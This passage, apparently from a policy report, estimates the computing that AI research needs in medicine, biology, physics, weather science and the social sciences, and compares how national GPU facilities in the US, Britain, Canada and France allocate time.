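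Computing needs in medical AI research can grow quickly. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) trained a model to check X-ray reports. One standard training run took 13 to 17 GPU-hours, but the whole study took about 317, which is still only two weeks on one GPU. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which trained brain-imaging models on datasets of different sizes, used about 10,300 GPU-hours, equivalent to 14 months on one GPU or 54 days on eight. Nearly half of that time went on the largest dataset.

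But these examples come from 2025 and 2026, and the cluster study covers papers up to 2020. Researchers then could reuse models trained on everyday photographs, but the large pathology models came later. Projects were also generally smaller, so fewer would have needed more than a workstation. The single-GPU models in Vergara-Richart and colleagues' review show that even an ambitious project doesn't always need a cluster.

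Privacy rules also complicate the explanation that access to clusters caused medical researchers to continue with AI. Researchers whose data can't leave the hospital can't analyze it on a university cluster elsewhere. If the explanation is right, many medical researchers must have used public data, data they were allowed to move, or a cluster inside the hospital's own security system.

The cluster could instead be a sign of a large teaching hospital, since cities with clusters often have one. These hospitals are more likely to have digital archives, engineers and staff who know how to get a project approved. Approval could itself explain why researchers continue, because a team that has spent a year getting access to records has a strong reason to write several papers from them, whatever computer it uses.

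Usage records from clusters and secure environments could help decide between these explanations. For each medical researcher's first and later AI papers, the analysis would need the GPU-hours used, whether the team trained a model or used an existing one, and whether the data could leave the hospital. If compute is the reason, GPU-hours should rise after the first paper, and the link with a local cluster should be strongest among researchers who ran jobs on it. If the link is just as strong among researchers who never used the cluster, that would suggest the hospital or its staff is the reason.

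Researchers could run another test using the recent spread of GPUs in British secure environments. DARE UK's *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025* (2026) covers 48 such environments, and the organisations in the survey support nearly 7,000 projects a year. Researchers could check whether teams already using AI were more likely to publish again in environments that gained GPUs between 2023 and 2025 than in those that didn't. They would have to allow for environments that bought GPUs because their users were already planning more AI work.

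## Computing needs in biology, physics, weather science and the social sciences

Physicists and materials scientists run some of the largest calculations in research, and biologists use models that took more than a million GPU-hours to train. Yet Bianchini and colleagues found no clear link between having a cluster nearby and first use of AI in any of these fields. The computing may happen off campus, another organisation may have already paid for the training, or the work may be light enough for a workstation. Each explanation has some support, but how much varies by field.

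### How much computing most AI research uses

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, provide good evidence that most AI work in science needs little computing. They listed 1,629 foundation models and found 522,248 papers that cite them. They then used a language model to classify, from the text around each citation, whether the paper used the foundation model, adapted it or only mentioned it. In 2024, about 1.5% of all papers used or adapted a foundation model. The share was 38% in linguistics, 19% in computer science and 4.3% in engineering.

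Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had under 1 billion parameters, and about two-fifths had under 100 million. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB of memory plus some working space, so a 24 GB gaming card is often enough. Vision models, which interpret images, accounted for nearly half of the use in 2024. Language models were the most used only in psychology, economics and linguistics.

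Scientists may choose small models because they can't run large ones, an explanation Trišović and colleagues lean towards. They point out that the average model built in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used, and that papers using a model ten times as large received about 1.2 times as many citations. As with GPU counts, the link with citations may only reflect the laboratories' money and reputation. In molecular biology, some small models do better than large ones. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion.

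Acknowledgements in papers also suggest that few AI projects need a supercomputer. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) searched more than five million AI papers for acknowledgements of HPC facilities. In 2024, about 1% of AI papers acknowledged one, while 16% of the papers that acknowledged HPC used AI. The search caught only 62–70% of HPC users, so the share of AI papers that used HPC is probably nearer 1.5%. It would also miss a group that used its own GPU server and didn't acknowledge it.

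Papers that combined AI with HPC are a small minority, but in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 5% of them were among the 1% most cited. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov accept that this may be because stronger researchers and elite institutions adopted both technologies earlier.

More recent counts show AI spreading through the natural sciences. Stanford HAI puts the AI share of 2025 papers at 8.8% in Earth science, 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences. These figures are higher than those of Trišović and colleagues because they cover AI in general, not just papers that used a particular foundation model.

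*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Purificato, Bili et al., 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also describes AI adoption as uneven across the sciences. It credits open datasets, pretrained models and shared computing with letting smaller institutions take part, and it recommends more investment in HPC. However, its publication counts can't show which of the three helped most. If it was mostly the free pretrained models, investing in HPC would help small institutions less than the report implies.

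### Biology: expensive models and cheap predictions

The largest biological models need far more computing power than a university cluster can provide. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model that learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and compares its training with that of other models. The table adds figures from the software library MultiMolecule for ESMC, a family of protein models. The last column assumes that each H100 GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

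| Model | Learns from | Parameters | Training operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 740,000 |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²³ | 420,000 |
| ESMC, largest | Proteins | 6 billion | 2.37 × 10²³ | 165,000 |
| ESMC, medium | Proteins | 600 million | 2.17 × 10²² | 15,000 |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 7 billion | 1.26 × 10²² | 8,800 |

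A node with eight H100s would need 22 years to train Evo 2, but only about 11 weeks to train the medium ESMC model. Even the Arc Institute, the non-profit laboratory that led the work on Evo 2, relied on NVIDIA, which gave the team access to 2,000 H100s through a cloud service. At the speed in the table, training on those H100s would have taken about a month. It took several months, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, so it probably used much more GPU time than these estimates suggest.

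Some important biological models need less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that specialised models such as AlphaFold use about a tenth as much as the leading protein language models.

Using a finished model costs very little by comparison. ESMFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, takes 15.8 seconds on an H100 for a protein of 1,024 amino acids, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. At that rate, predicting the shapes of all the proteins in a bacterium that has 4,000 of them would take about 18 GPU-hours, or $35 at $2 per hour. Most bacterial proteins are much shorter, so the real cost would be lower.

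Biologists often don't need to run a model, because someone has already published the prediction. The ESM Atlas, a free database, holds more than a billion predicted structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold Database, according to Lab Manager's *How a New Protein-Folding AI Generates Over One Billion Structures for Research*. For new proteins, Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* lets researchers run the models on Biohub's platform or download them. Evo 2 also has a web interface. For those who download it, the 7-billion-parameter version fits on one ordinary GPU, since it needs about 13 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The 40-billion-parameter version needs 80.6 GB, slightly more than an 80 GB card can hold.

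Free models help less with subjects that their developers left out. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from their model's training data, to make it less useful for designing dangerous ones. In their tests, the model's scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. A virologist would therefore need another model, or the data and computing to adapt this one. Biohub also restricts work on controlled pathogens and toxins on its platform. Researchers with a legitimate reason can request wider access, but those with their own GPU can run the released models without waiting for an answer.

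The near-zero estimate for first use in biology seems to fit the idea that someone else has paid for the training. Free image models and light computing work explain the result better than protein models do, because the study's data end in 2020 and AlphaFold's public database opened only in 2021. Biologists could already download image models such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, which scientists used widely, and adapting one to count cells takes one GPU at most. A study of later years would have to include protein models, and it might find an even weaker link.

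### Physics: computing that belongs to the experiment

Physicists often get their computing through an experiment instead of a university. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, distributes its data to a grid of about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. A physicist on one of its experiments can submit a job from a small university with no cluster, and the grid will run it wherever there is room. Theorists who simulate quarks or the growth of galaxies usually apply for computing time at a national centre.

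A nearby cluster is therefore a particularly poor measure of access in physics, since Bianchini and colleagues would record the physicist at the small university as having no access. An odds ratio of 1.5 can shrink to about 1.26 if access is misrecorded for one scientist in five, and to about 1.08 if it is misrecorded for two in five, which is possible in physics.

The true effect behind the estimate of 1.11 for first use in physics could therefore be large or zero. A better study would record which experiments each physicist belonged to and which national centres had granted them computing time.

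Some AI in particle physics has to run on special chips beside the detector instead of on a computing cluster. Bunches of protons cross inside the Large Hadron Collider up to 40 million times a second, far too often for the experiments to save everything, so electronics at the detector select what to keep within a few millionths of a second. Physicists have to shrink a neural network to fit on these chips before it can help with the selection. A university GPU is useful for designing and training such a small network, but the hard part is making it fast enough.

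Astronomers' main problem is often the volume of data. According to Stanford HAI, Multimodal Universe, a public collection of images and measurements, totals about 100 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take more than nine days, and few departments have space for it. UC Berkeley, New York University and the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute, built AION-1, a model trained on more than 200 million stars, galaxies and other objects. The largest version has 3.1 billion parameters, which take up about 6 GB at 16 bits each. An astronomer can therefore run AION-1 on one graphics card without storing the surveys used to train it.

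Physicists also tend to use old models. Trišović and colleagues found that the foundation models in physics papers were six years old on average, the longest lag of any field they compared. Models of that age are mostly small, so the AI step may add little to the computing an experiment already needs to collect and process its data.

### Weather: expensive training and nearly free forecasts

Bianchini and colleagues give no separate estimate for weather science, where training a model and using it can require very different amounts of computing. AI forecasting models learn from past weather, and public weather centres have already done the most computationally demanding part of preparing that data. They combine old observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the state of the whole atmosphere, hour by hour, over decades. The result, called a reanalysis, serves much the same purpose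 as the quantum calculations that chemists use as training data, except that the centres have produced it once and share it for free.

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model published in 2023, on 39 years of reanalysis data. Each snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 236 million numbers, or 0.94 GB at four bytes each. At four snapshots a day, the full dataset is about 54 terabytes. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. The model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, so training took as much computing as at least 1.3 million forecasts. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, training would cost about $43,000 and a forecast about three cents.

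FourCastNet 3, one of the newer models, can forecast 60 days of global weather in under four minutes, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI also finds that companies lead in developing large weather and climate models, while governments and universities supply the data.

A university group with one good GPU can run thousands of forecasts with a released weather model, check how it handles heatwaves or rare storms, and adapt it to a region. The group can also train a new model on a coarser grid. Spacing the grid points four times as far apart in each direction cuts their number to a sixteenth. If the computing fell in proportion, training a model like GraphCast would take about 1,340 chip-hours, or a week on eight chips.

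Stanford HAI describes Aardvark Weather as the first AI system to run the whole forecasting process, from raw observations to the final forecast. A team led from the University of Cambridge developed it, using a much coarser grid than GraphCast's. Academics can still try new approaches to forecasting, but they have more trouble finding out which parts of a full-size model matter, because they would have to train it many times. Training ten versions of GraphCast would occupy eight chips for about three years and require 54 terabytes of storage fast enough to keep the chips busy. Very few universities could produce their own global reanalysis.

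### Materials science: too few scientists to tell

The coefficient for first use in materials science was −0.169, an odds ratio of 0.84, which is puzzling because materials scientists use many of the same methods and models of atomic forces as chemists.

That estimate rests on only 1,022 observations. If each observation is one scientist, there were 511 pairs. If about 40% of those pairs differed in access to a cluster, as estimated for the whole sample, only about 200 are informative. In a model with no other variables, 200 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.14 for the log odds ratio and a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 1.11 for the odds ratio, and the real interval is probably wider.

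The materials estimate would then differ from the chemistry one by about 2.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.12 after correcting for all 15 comparisons between fields. The study therefore doesn't establish that clusters matter less to materials scientists than to chemists, let alone that having a cluster discourages anyone from using AI. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that chemists need clusters for their training data.

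Chemistry and materials science may still differ in how they use AI. Trişović and colleagues found that the use of foundation models grew by 162% a year in chemistry over three years, but by only 29% in materials science. Models made for biology are the most common type in chemistry papers, so chemists working on proteins and drugs may account for much of that growth. Materials scientists have little reason to study either. A university planning a machine can learn more from what its materials scientists calculate than from the −0.169.

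### Psychology, social science and the humanities

Most AI projects in these fields involve text, and researchers can do them by paying a company to run a language model. For example, a political scientist might want to sort 100,000 newspaper articles by topic. Each article has about 750 words, or 1,000 tokens, and the accompanying instructions and examples add 500 more. The model's answer for each article takes 20 tokens. In total, the model reads 150 million tokens and writes 2 million.

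Prices change often, so the table uses round figures from the range that companies have typically charged. In the table, a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written, and one of the strongest models costs $5 and $25. A researcher could also run an open model with 8 billion parameters on a rented H100 for $2 an hour. At two operations per parameter per token, the job needs 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take just under seven hours at a cautious estimate of 100 trillion operations a second.

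| Way of sorting 100,000 articles | Cost |
|---|---|
| Open model on a rented GPU | $14 |
| Small company model | $16 |
| Strong company model | $800 |
| Strong company model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning per article | $2,050 |

A careful study costs more than a single run, because the researcher might try several wordings of the instructions and repeat the whole job with three models to see whether the results change. Someone also has to check the answers. If two people each label 1,000 articles by hand, at two minutes an article and $20 an hour, the checking costs about $1,330. Cheaper computing won't reduce that cost, which is more than 80 times the cost of running the small model.

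The $14 option requires someone who can set up the model, and a history department may have more trouble finding that person than the money. The effort can still be worthwhile, because some researchers can't send interviews or medical histories to an outside company. The Joint Research Centre solves this problem for its staff by hosting language models in its data centre, and Purificato and colleagues note that it doesn't share prompts or answers with third parties. A university could do the same for its psychologists with a few shared GPUs.

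A company can also withdraw a model that a study depends on. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A third of the papers with closed models used at least one that its provider had shut down by June 2026, so nobody could repeat those experiments exactly. The share may be lower in social science, because language researchers adopt new models faster than most.

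Scientists are also abandoning language models sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 models in scientific papers. Models reached peak use about 27% sooner with each successive release year. A social scientist who starts a three-year project with the best available model may finish after most colleagues have stopped using it. Keeping a copy of an open model lets researchers repeat the analysis, and rerunning it on 100,000 articles would take one GPU less than a day.

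Purificato and colleagues describe archaeologists who use AI to look for ancient sites in satellite images and laser scans of the ground. Scanning a whole country could occupy several GPUs for weeks, and someone still has to visit the sites.

### The fields compared

The table describes typical projects and includes chemistry and medicine for comparison. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence for each field, and every field has exceptions.

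| Field | Where large-scale training happens | What local work needs | Usual bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Companies, national laboratories and some university groups | Many ordinary processors for quantum calculations, and one GPU for fine-tuning | Calculating the training data |
| Materials science | Much the same as in chemistry | Much the same as in chemistry | Calculating the training data |
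| Medicine | Companies and large medical schools | One to eight GPUs, often inside a secure system | Permission to use patient data |
| Biology | Companies, and research institutes with donated hardware | A web browser or one GPU | Laboratory tests of the predictions |
| Particle physics | The experiments' own grids and national centres | An account on the grid, and a GPU for designing small networks | Speed at the detector |
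| Astronomy | Universities and private institutes | One or a few GPUs, and a lot of storage | Storing and moving survey data |
| Weather science | Companies and public weather centres | One GPU for forecasts; eight or more, with about 50 terabytes of storage, for training | Repeated training at full detail |
| Psychology, social science and humanities | Companies | A small budget for paid models, or one shared GPU | Checking answers by hand, and technical help |

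## Shared national computing facilities and how they divide their time

Most of the work in the fields above fits on a few GPUs. But a hospital group that wants to train on its whole archive, or a weather group that wants to train a full-size model ten times, needs far more for a few months, and few universities will buy a machine for one project. National facilities let such groups share a large machine, usually free of charge. Demand for GPUs nearly always exceeds supply, so somebody has to decide who gets time and how much.

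### Why governments pay for shared machines

Sharing saves money because research groups use large machines in bursts. Suppose 26 groups each need 64 GPUs for two weeks a year. If each group bought its own, they would own 1,664 GPUs, and each GPU would sit idle for 50 weeks a year. A single set of 64 could serve all the groups in turn. Real requests overlap, so a shared machine needs more than 64 GPUs or some groups have to wait, but it can still have far fewer than 1,664.

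Canada's published figures allow a rough estimate of what GPU time costs on its national platform. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the platform, measures this time in reference GPU units (RGUs), which give faster chips a higher weight. It values one RGU for a year at C$1,167.07, including the cost of buying and running the machines and supporting their users. Its *RAC application guide* counts an H100 as 12.2 RGUs, so a year on an H100 costs about C$14,200, or C$1.63 an hour. That is around US$1.20, compared with the $2 an hour that Olmo 3's developers assumed for a rented H100. The Canadian figure is a little low because it assumes that the chip is available every hour of the year.

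A national facility can also serve researchers whose universities have no high-performance computing, such as the professor at a liberal arts college with four gaming cards, but public ownership doesn't guarantee them access. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from Britain's science ministry, DSIT, describes the country's public machines as routinely oversubscribed, split between disciplines and often closed to newcomers, and reports that some researchers had limited their ambitions in response.

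Finally, a public machine gives researchers some independence from companies. Hazell (2026) describes in *UK Sovereign AI* how Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, within days of their launch. A US export order had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic cut off all customers instead of blocking only some. Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable by November 2026, but a group in the middle of an experiment would already have lost its model, whereas an open model on a public machine would have kept running. Hazell works for the Bristol centre that operates Britain's largest AI supercomputer, so this is partly an argument for the centre's own services.

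Researchers who use public machines depend on the government instead of a company, though the machines still come with a reliance on a few chip makers. British officials reserve the right to pause researchers' access when an urgent national project needs the machine. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) began cancelling selected research grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Researchers whose topics have fallen out of political favour may be no safer on a public machine than on a rented one.

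### The United States: a network of borrowed machines

The NSF launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It pools time on computers that federal agencies and companies already run, and researchers and teachers apply for that time through one website. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. Government Executive names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The partners give computing time, datasets, access to models, software licences and staff expertise, but not money.

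The pilot had connected more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states after 18 months, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports a total of about 900 across all 50 states a year later. The pilot therefore added roughly 42 teams a month during that year, up from 22 a month before. NSF reports over 800 research projects, probably because it counts teaching separately. These figures don't measure how much computing each team received, and a class that used a donated chatbot may count the same as a group that trained a model.

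Donations let the NSF start within months instead of waiting years for a new machine. But the companies decide what to give and for how long, which weakens the claim to independence. A researcher who wants to publish unflattering tests of a company's model might hesitate to rely on that company's hardware, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw it.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On 1 September 2026, the NSF announced a permanent home for it, the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on a five-year, $35 million award. According to Bruch, its duties include building a single national website, coordinating the partners, training and supporting users, running a forum for users' complaints and suggestions, and gradually taking over the work of the pilot.

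The award doesn't pay for computers for researchers' projects. NSF ruled this out in its call for proposals, along with research projects and competitions to choose which machines join the network. The $7 million a year would in any case keep only about 400 rented H100s running, at $2 an hour each. The operations centre should make existing machines easier to find and use, but any new capacity will have to come from other budgets or from donors. Some will come from a large NSF computing facility that the Texas centre leads, and NSF has a separate programme to expand regional access to computing.

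The NAIRR's future is also less certain than its description as "permanent" implies. The NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and can renew the award for another five years, but continued funding depends on the agency's priorities and the money available. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish the NAIRR in law, but that the NAIRR still had no permanent legal status in September. Until Congress passes such a bill, the NAIRR depends on resources that agencies can spare and companies choose to lend.

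### Britain: a few large machines for AI

Britain instead bought computers specifically for AI. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs. In 2026, Cambridge launched Zenith to replace Dawn. Zenith cost £36 million and is about six times as powerful, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Researchers have been able to apply for Zenith in place of Dawn since 15 October 2026.

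Zenith uses AMD's MI355X chip, which is also very fast at the double-precision arithmetic that quantum chemists need. The University of Cambridge describes Zenith as a machine for both simulation and AI. A chemist could therefore calculate training data and train a model on it using the same computer, if the software runs on AMD chips.

The government plans to spend over £1 billion to make the AIRR 20 times as powerful by 2030, which DSIT expresses as an increase from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. If nearly all of the 21 comes from Isambard-AI, each of its chips contributes about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is almost four times the 16-bit peak of the closely related H100, so the total must count arithmetic at lower precision. If each chip ran at the 400 trillion operations a second that an H100 achieves in real training runs, all of Isambard-AI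 would reach only about 2.2 exaflops.

Twenty times the original capacity would equal about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's chips. This would greatly expand what British academics can do, though Google DeepMind already had the equivalent of at least 1 million H100s in late 2025.

Much of the increase will arrive late. The largest item so far is a £750 million supercomputer that the UK government expects to be ready in 2030 but was still seeking a site for in 2026. Hazell says £400 million of the cost is for specialised chips, some of which British firms are still developing. The government hopes its order will help these firms grow. That is a reasonable aim for industrial policy, but it adds a risk for scientists, who mainly need hardware that works with their existing software. A separate £750 million will pay for the successor to ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, which also serves conventional simulation.

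The older public machines can't easily make up the shortfall. In July 2025, DSIT warned that most of them would reach the end of their service lives within 18 months. It plans to keep the government's dedicated supercomputers for training and add rented cloud computing, mainly for running trained models and handling sudden peaks in demand.

### What a British award is worth in GPUs

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out the three main routes by which researchers can apply for the AIRR. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research. Dividing an award's GPU-hours by the number of hours in its period gives the number of GPUs the project could run constantly. For example, 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, or about 2,190 hours, would keep about 4.6 GPUs running.

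| Route | Open to | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Under 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium businesses | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| AI open access, smallest award | Universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 | 6 or 12 months | 11 or 6 |
| AI open access, largest award | Universities, companies and other organisations | 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 320 or 160 |

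A Gateway award is small by supercomputer standards, but it would cover the 7-billion-parameter training run from the first section twice, or the final training of the OpenMidnight pathology model about 30 times. It also lets a group run 64 GPUs at once for six and a half days, which a group with only four GPUs of its own cannot do. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* says that a project that has used over 90% of its hours can request another 50% if it has enough time left to use the extra hours.

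The largest allocation, 1.4 million GPU-hours, could train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model more than five times, enough for the controlled comparisons between large models that academics usually can't afford. But the latest call offered only about 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. That could support at most five projects of the largest size, or 160 of the smallest.

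An academic project that needs 30,000 GPU-hours fits none of these routes well. It is too big for Gateway, even with the extra 50%, and too small for the open access call, and Rapid Access is open only to businesses. A researcher may submit several Gateway applications, but each must be for a self-contained project. The LinMix study of training data, which used about 51,000 GPU-hours, would only just have qualified for the open access call.

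Gateway gives priority to people who have never used the AIRR, whereas the open access call is for applicants who can show that they have used GPUs before and that their research can't progress without more. Starting beginners on smaller awards makes sense, because a beginner who asks for a million hours may waste most of them. An earlier UKRI scheme, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offered awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. Groups that had not held a smaller award had to spend their first month proving that their work would run properly on the machine.

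### Selection that is partly random

British officials choose some projects by lottery. The UK government's *AI open access call* of summer 2026 explains how this works for the largest awards.

Applicants first review one another's proposals, so UKRI doesn't have to find outside experts to do it. Each applicant scores up to five proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own chance of an award. UKRI divides applicants into pools and gives them proposals from a different pool, so they can't improve their own position by marking down rivals.

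Each proposal then falls into one of three tiers based on its scores. Suppose one pool has 2 million GPU-hours and the requests in its top tier total 1.2 million. Those proposals all succeed, leaving 800,000 hours. If the middle tier has ten proposals for 200,000 hours each, officials can draw four at random, which gives each a 40% chance. Bottom-tier proposals get nothing. If the top-tier requests had totaled 3 million hours, officials would have held the draw among those proposals instead, and the middle tier would also have received nothing.

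The argument for a lottery is that reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but can't reliably rank ten decent ones. The middle of a ranking would depend heavily on which reviewers each proposal got, and perhaps on how famous the applicant was. A draw treats everyone in it equally, but the losers may have written a good proposal and reviewed five others for nothing. Only proposals that pass a quality threshold can enter the draw, and officials make the final decision.

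The UK government used a panel of independent scientists and computing experts for its previous large call, in November 2025. Its *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours per project. A panel can discuss a proposal and notice when two reviewers have misunderstood it, which isn't possible when rival applicants score proposals separately. But panels take up a lot of senior people's time and can handle only a limited number of applications.

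Random selection could also help to show whether more computing leads to better research, a question that studies of supercomputers have struggled to answer. Groups that win a draw should, on average, be otherwise similar to groups that lose it. If UKRI followed both for a few years and compared their papers, any clear difference would be due to the computing time. One call would probably have too few projects for this, so UKRI would have to combine several calls. It would also need to record what the losing groups did next, since some will have found GPUs elsewhere.

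### Canada: everyone gets less

Canada holds an annual national competition for academics who need more than a modest amount of computing. It divides the limited supply among successful applicants instead of using a lottery, so most of them receive only part of what they requested. The table compares the GPU results for two years, using figures from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results* and its report on the 2025 round.

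| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Granted | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of requests granted | 21% | 31% |

Canadian academics asked for the equivalent of about 3,600 H100 chips for the whole of 2025 and received about 1,120. The national facilities' entire capacity was equivalent to about 1,600 H100s, less than a third of the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

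New machines tripled GPU capacity between the two rounds, but researchers also nearly doubled their requests. If they had asked for the same amount as in 2024, the 2025 grants would have covered 57% of it. The capacity of ordinary processors also tripled, but requests for them rose by only 10%, and the share granted went from 43% to 84%. A country seems able to supply enough conventional computing to meet demand, while demand for GPUs grew almost as soon as more became available. Some of that growth probably came from researchers who had been asking for less than they wanted because they expected to be refused, and some from researchers who were new to AI.

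As an example of how a request shrinks, suppose a computer science group wants eight H100s for a year, or 8 × 12.2 = 97.6 RGU-years.

Technical staff first check whether the group has chosen a suitable machine, its software runs efficiently there, and the amount requested is reasonable. A committee of academics in the same broad discipline then scores the project. Under the application guide, reviewers should judge a project on whether it is feasible and needs the resources requested, "not on why it is important". The British open access call, by contrast, requires a project to match one of the government's priority areas, such as fusion energy or medical research.

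The Alliance then reduces the request. For ordinary processors, it uses a formula based on the score and the size of the request, and in 2025 any project that scored below 2.1 out of 5 got nothing. The average score was 3.9. For GPUs, it considers the score, the technical justification, the research area, and the group's size and past GPU use.

If our group receives the average share of 31%, it gets about 30 RGU-years, equivalent to two and a half H100s for a year, or about 21,800 GPU-hours instead of 70,080. It could do the 4,100-GPU-hour training run five times instead of 17. This might be enough to compare two methods, but not to repeat the comparison several times to check that the difference is real. The group can still use all eight GPUs at once, though it has to stop sooner, because an allocation sets its priority in the queue instead of reserving particular chips.

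A group at Dalhousie University that uses AI to monitor dairy cows and poultry had its request cut in the same way. It received 10 RGU-years for 2026–27, according to A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026). The competition doesn't accept GPU requests under 25 RGU-years on any one machine, so the group received at most 40% of what it requested. Its award is equivalent to two and a half of the smaller A100s.

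The 31% figure probably exaggerates the shortage among those who apply. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says that applicants find it hard to estimate their GPU needs, and that most ask for too much and then leave part of their awards unused. Applicants who expect their requests to be cut by two-thirds also have a reason to inflate them. The Alliance discourages this by taking past use into account, but that puts new groups at a disadvantage.

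However, the figure leaves out researchers who need less than 25 RGU-years, or about two H100s for a year. They can use the same machines without an allocation, but at lower priority and with no guaranteed amount. The competition gave out 70% of the GPU capacity in 2025, and people without an allocation share the rest. Short jobs that need few processors often start quickly, and some groups get more computing time this way than the competition's minimum. A patient student with small jobs may therefore hardly notice the shortage, while a group that needs 32 GPUs at once would struggle without an award.

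Canada is also planning a much larger machine. In November 2025 the country had none of the world's 50 most powerful supercomputers, and its newest academic system, Fir, ranked 78th, according to The Logic. The federal government has since invited proposals for a public AI supercomputer. The *Program guide* from ISED, the ministry in charge, requires the new system to work with the existing methods of dividing time. If requests for GPUs keep growing as they did in 2025, even a very large machine may not raise the share granted by much.

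### France and the European Union

Demand is also heavy in France, which has long run its national machines through a public agency called GENCI. In 2025, GENCI handled 2,489 requests for time at three computing centres, which had more than 6,000 active users. Applicants asked for 171 million GPU-hours, enough to occupy about 19,500 GPUs all year. This total can't be compared directly with Canada's or Britain's because it counts hours requested rather than granted, and because some of the French chips are older.

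GENCI decided in 2019 to put AI and simulation on the same machine instead of building a separate one for AI. According to GENCI, 2025 was the first year in which it gave more hours to using AI in other sciences than to research on AI itself. A shared machine makes this shift easier, since a physicist who starts using AI doesn't have to apply to a new facility or learn a new system.

The European Union helps its member countries pay for supercomputers such as MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. It has also set up AI factories, which combine time on these machines with data, training and technical help. The factories serve companies, especially small ones, as well as academics. GENCI leads the French one with Inria, the national institute for computer science.

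In November 2025, the European Commission launched a pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which is meant to bring together computing, data, funding and researchers from across the EU. Like the American NAIRR, RAISE coordinates resources that other organisations own, so its value to a researcher will depend on how much computing time those organisations make available.

### Price, length and waiting time

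The table compares the main ways for an academic to get time in the three countries with the clearest rules or the largest schemes.

| Scheme | Capacity | Price to an academic | Length of award | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | Whatever agencies and companies contribute | Free | Depends on the resource | Depends on the resource |
| Gateway (Britain) | A share of Isambard-AI and Zenith | Free | Up to 3 months | About a month |
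| AI open access (Britain) | 8 million GPU-hours in the 2026 call | Free | 6 or 12 months | At least 5 weeks after the deadline |
| Annual competition (Canada) | Equivalent to about 1,600 H100s in 2025 | Free | Usually a year | 5 months after the deadline |
| Use without an allocation (Canada) | Whatever award holders leave free | Free | No fixed limit | Depends on the queue |

Researchers who receive free computing time get no money with it. A group that wins a million GPU-hours still has to pay the people who write the software and run the experiments. About half of the AI researchers in Gelles and colleagues' survey said they would spend extra money on staff first. A group with no programmer may be unable to use even a small award before it expires.

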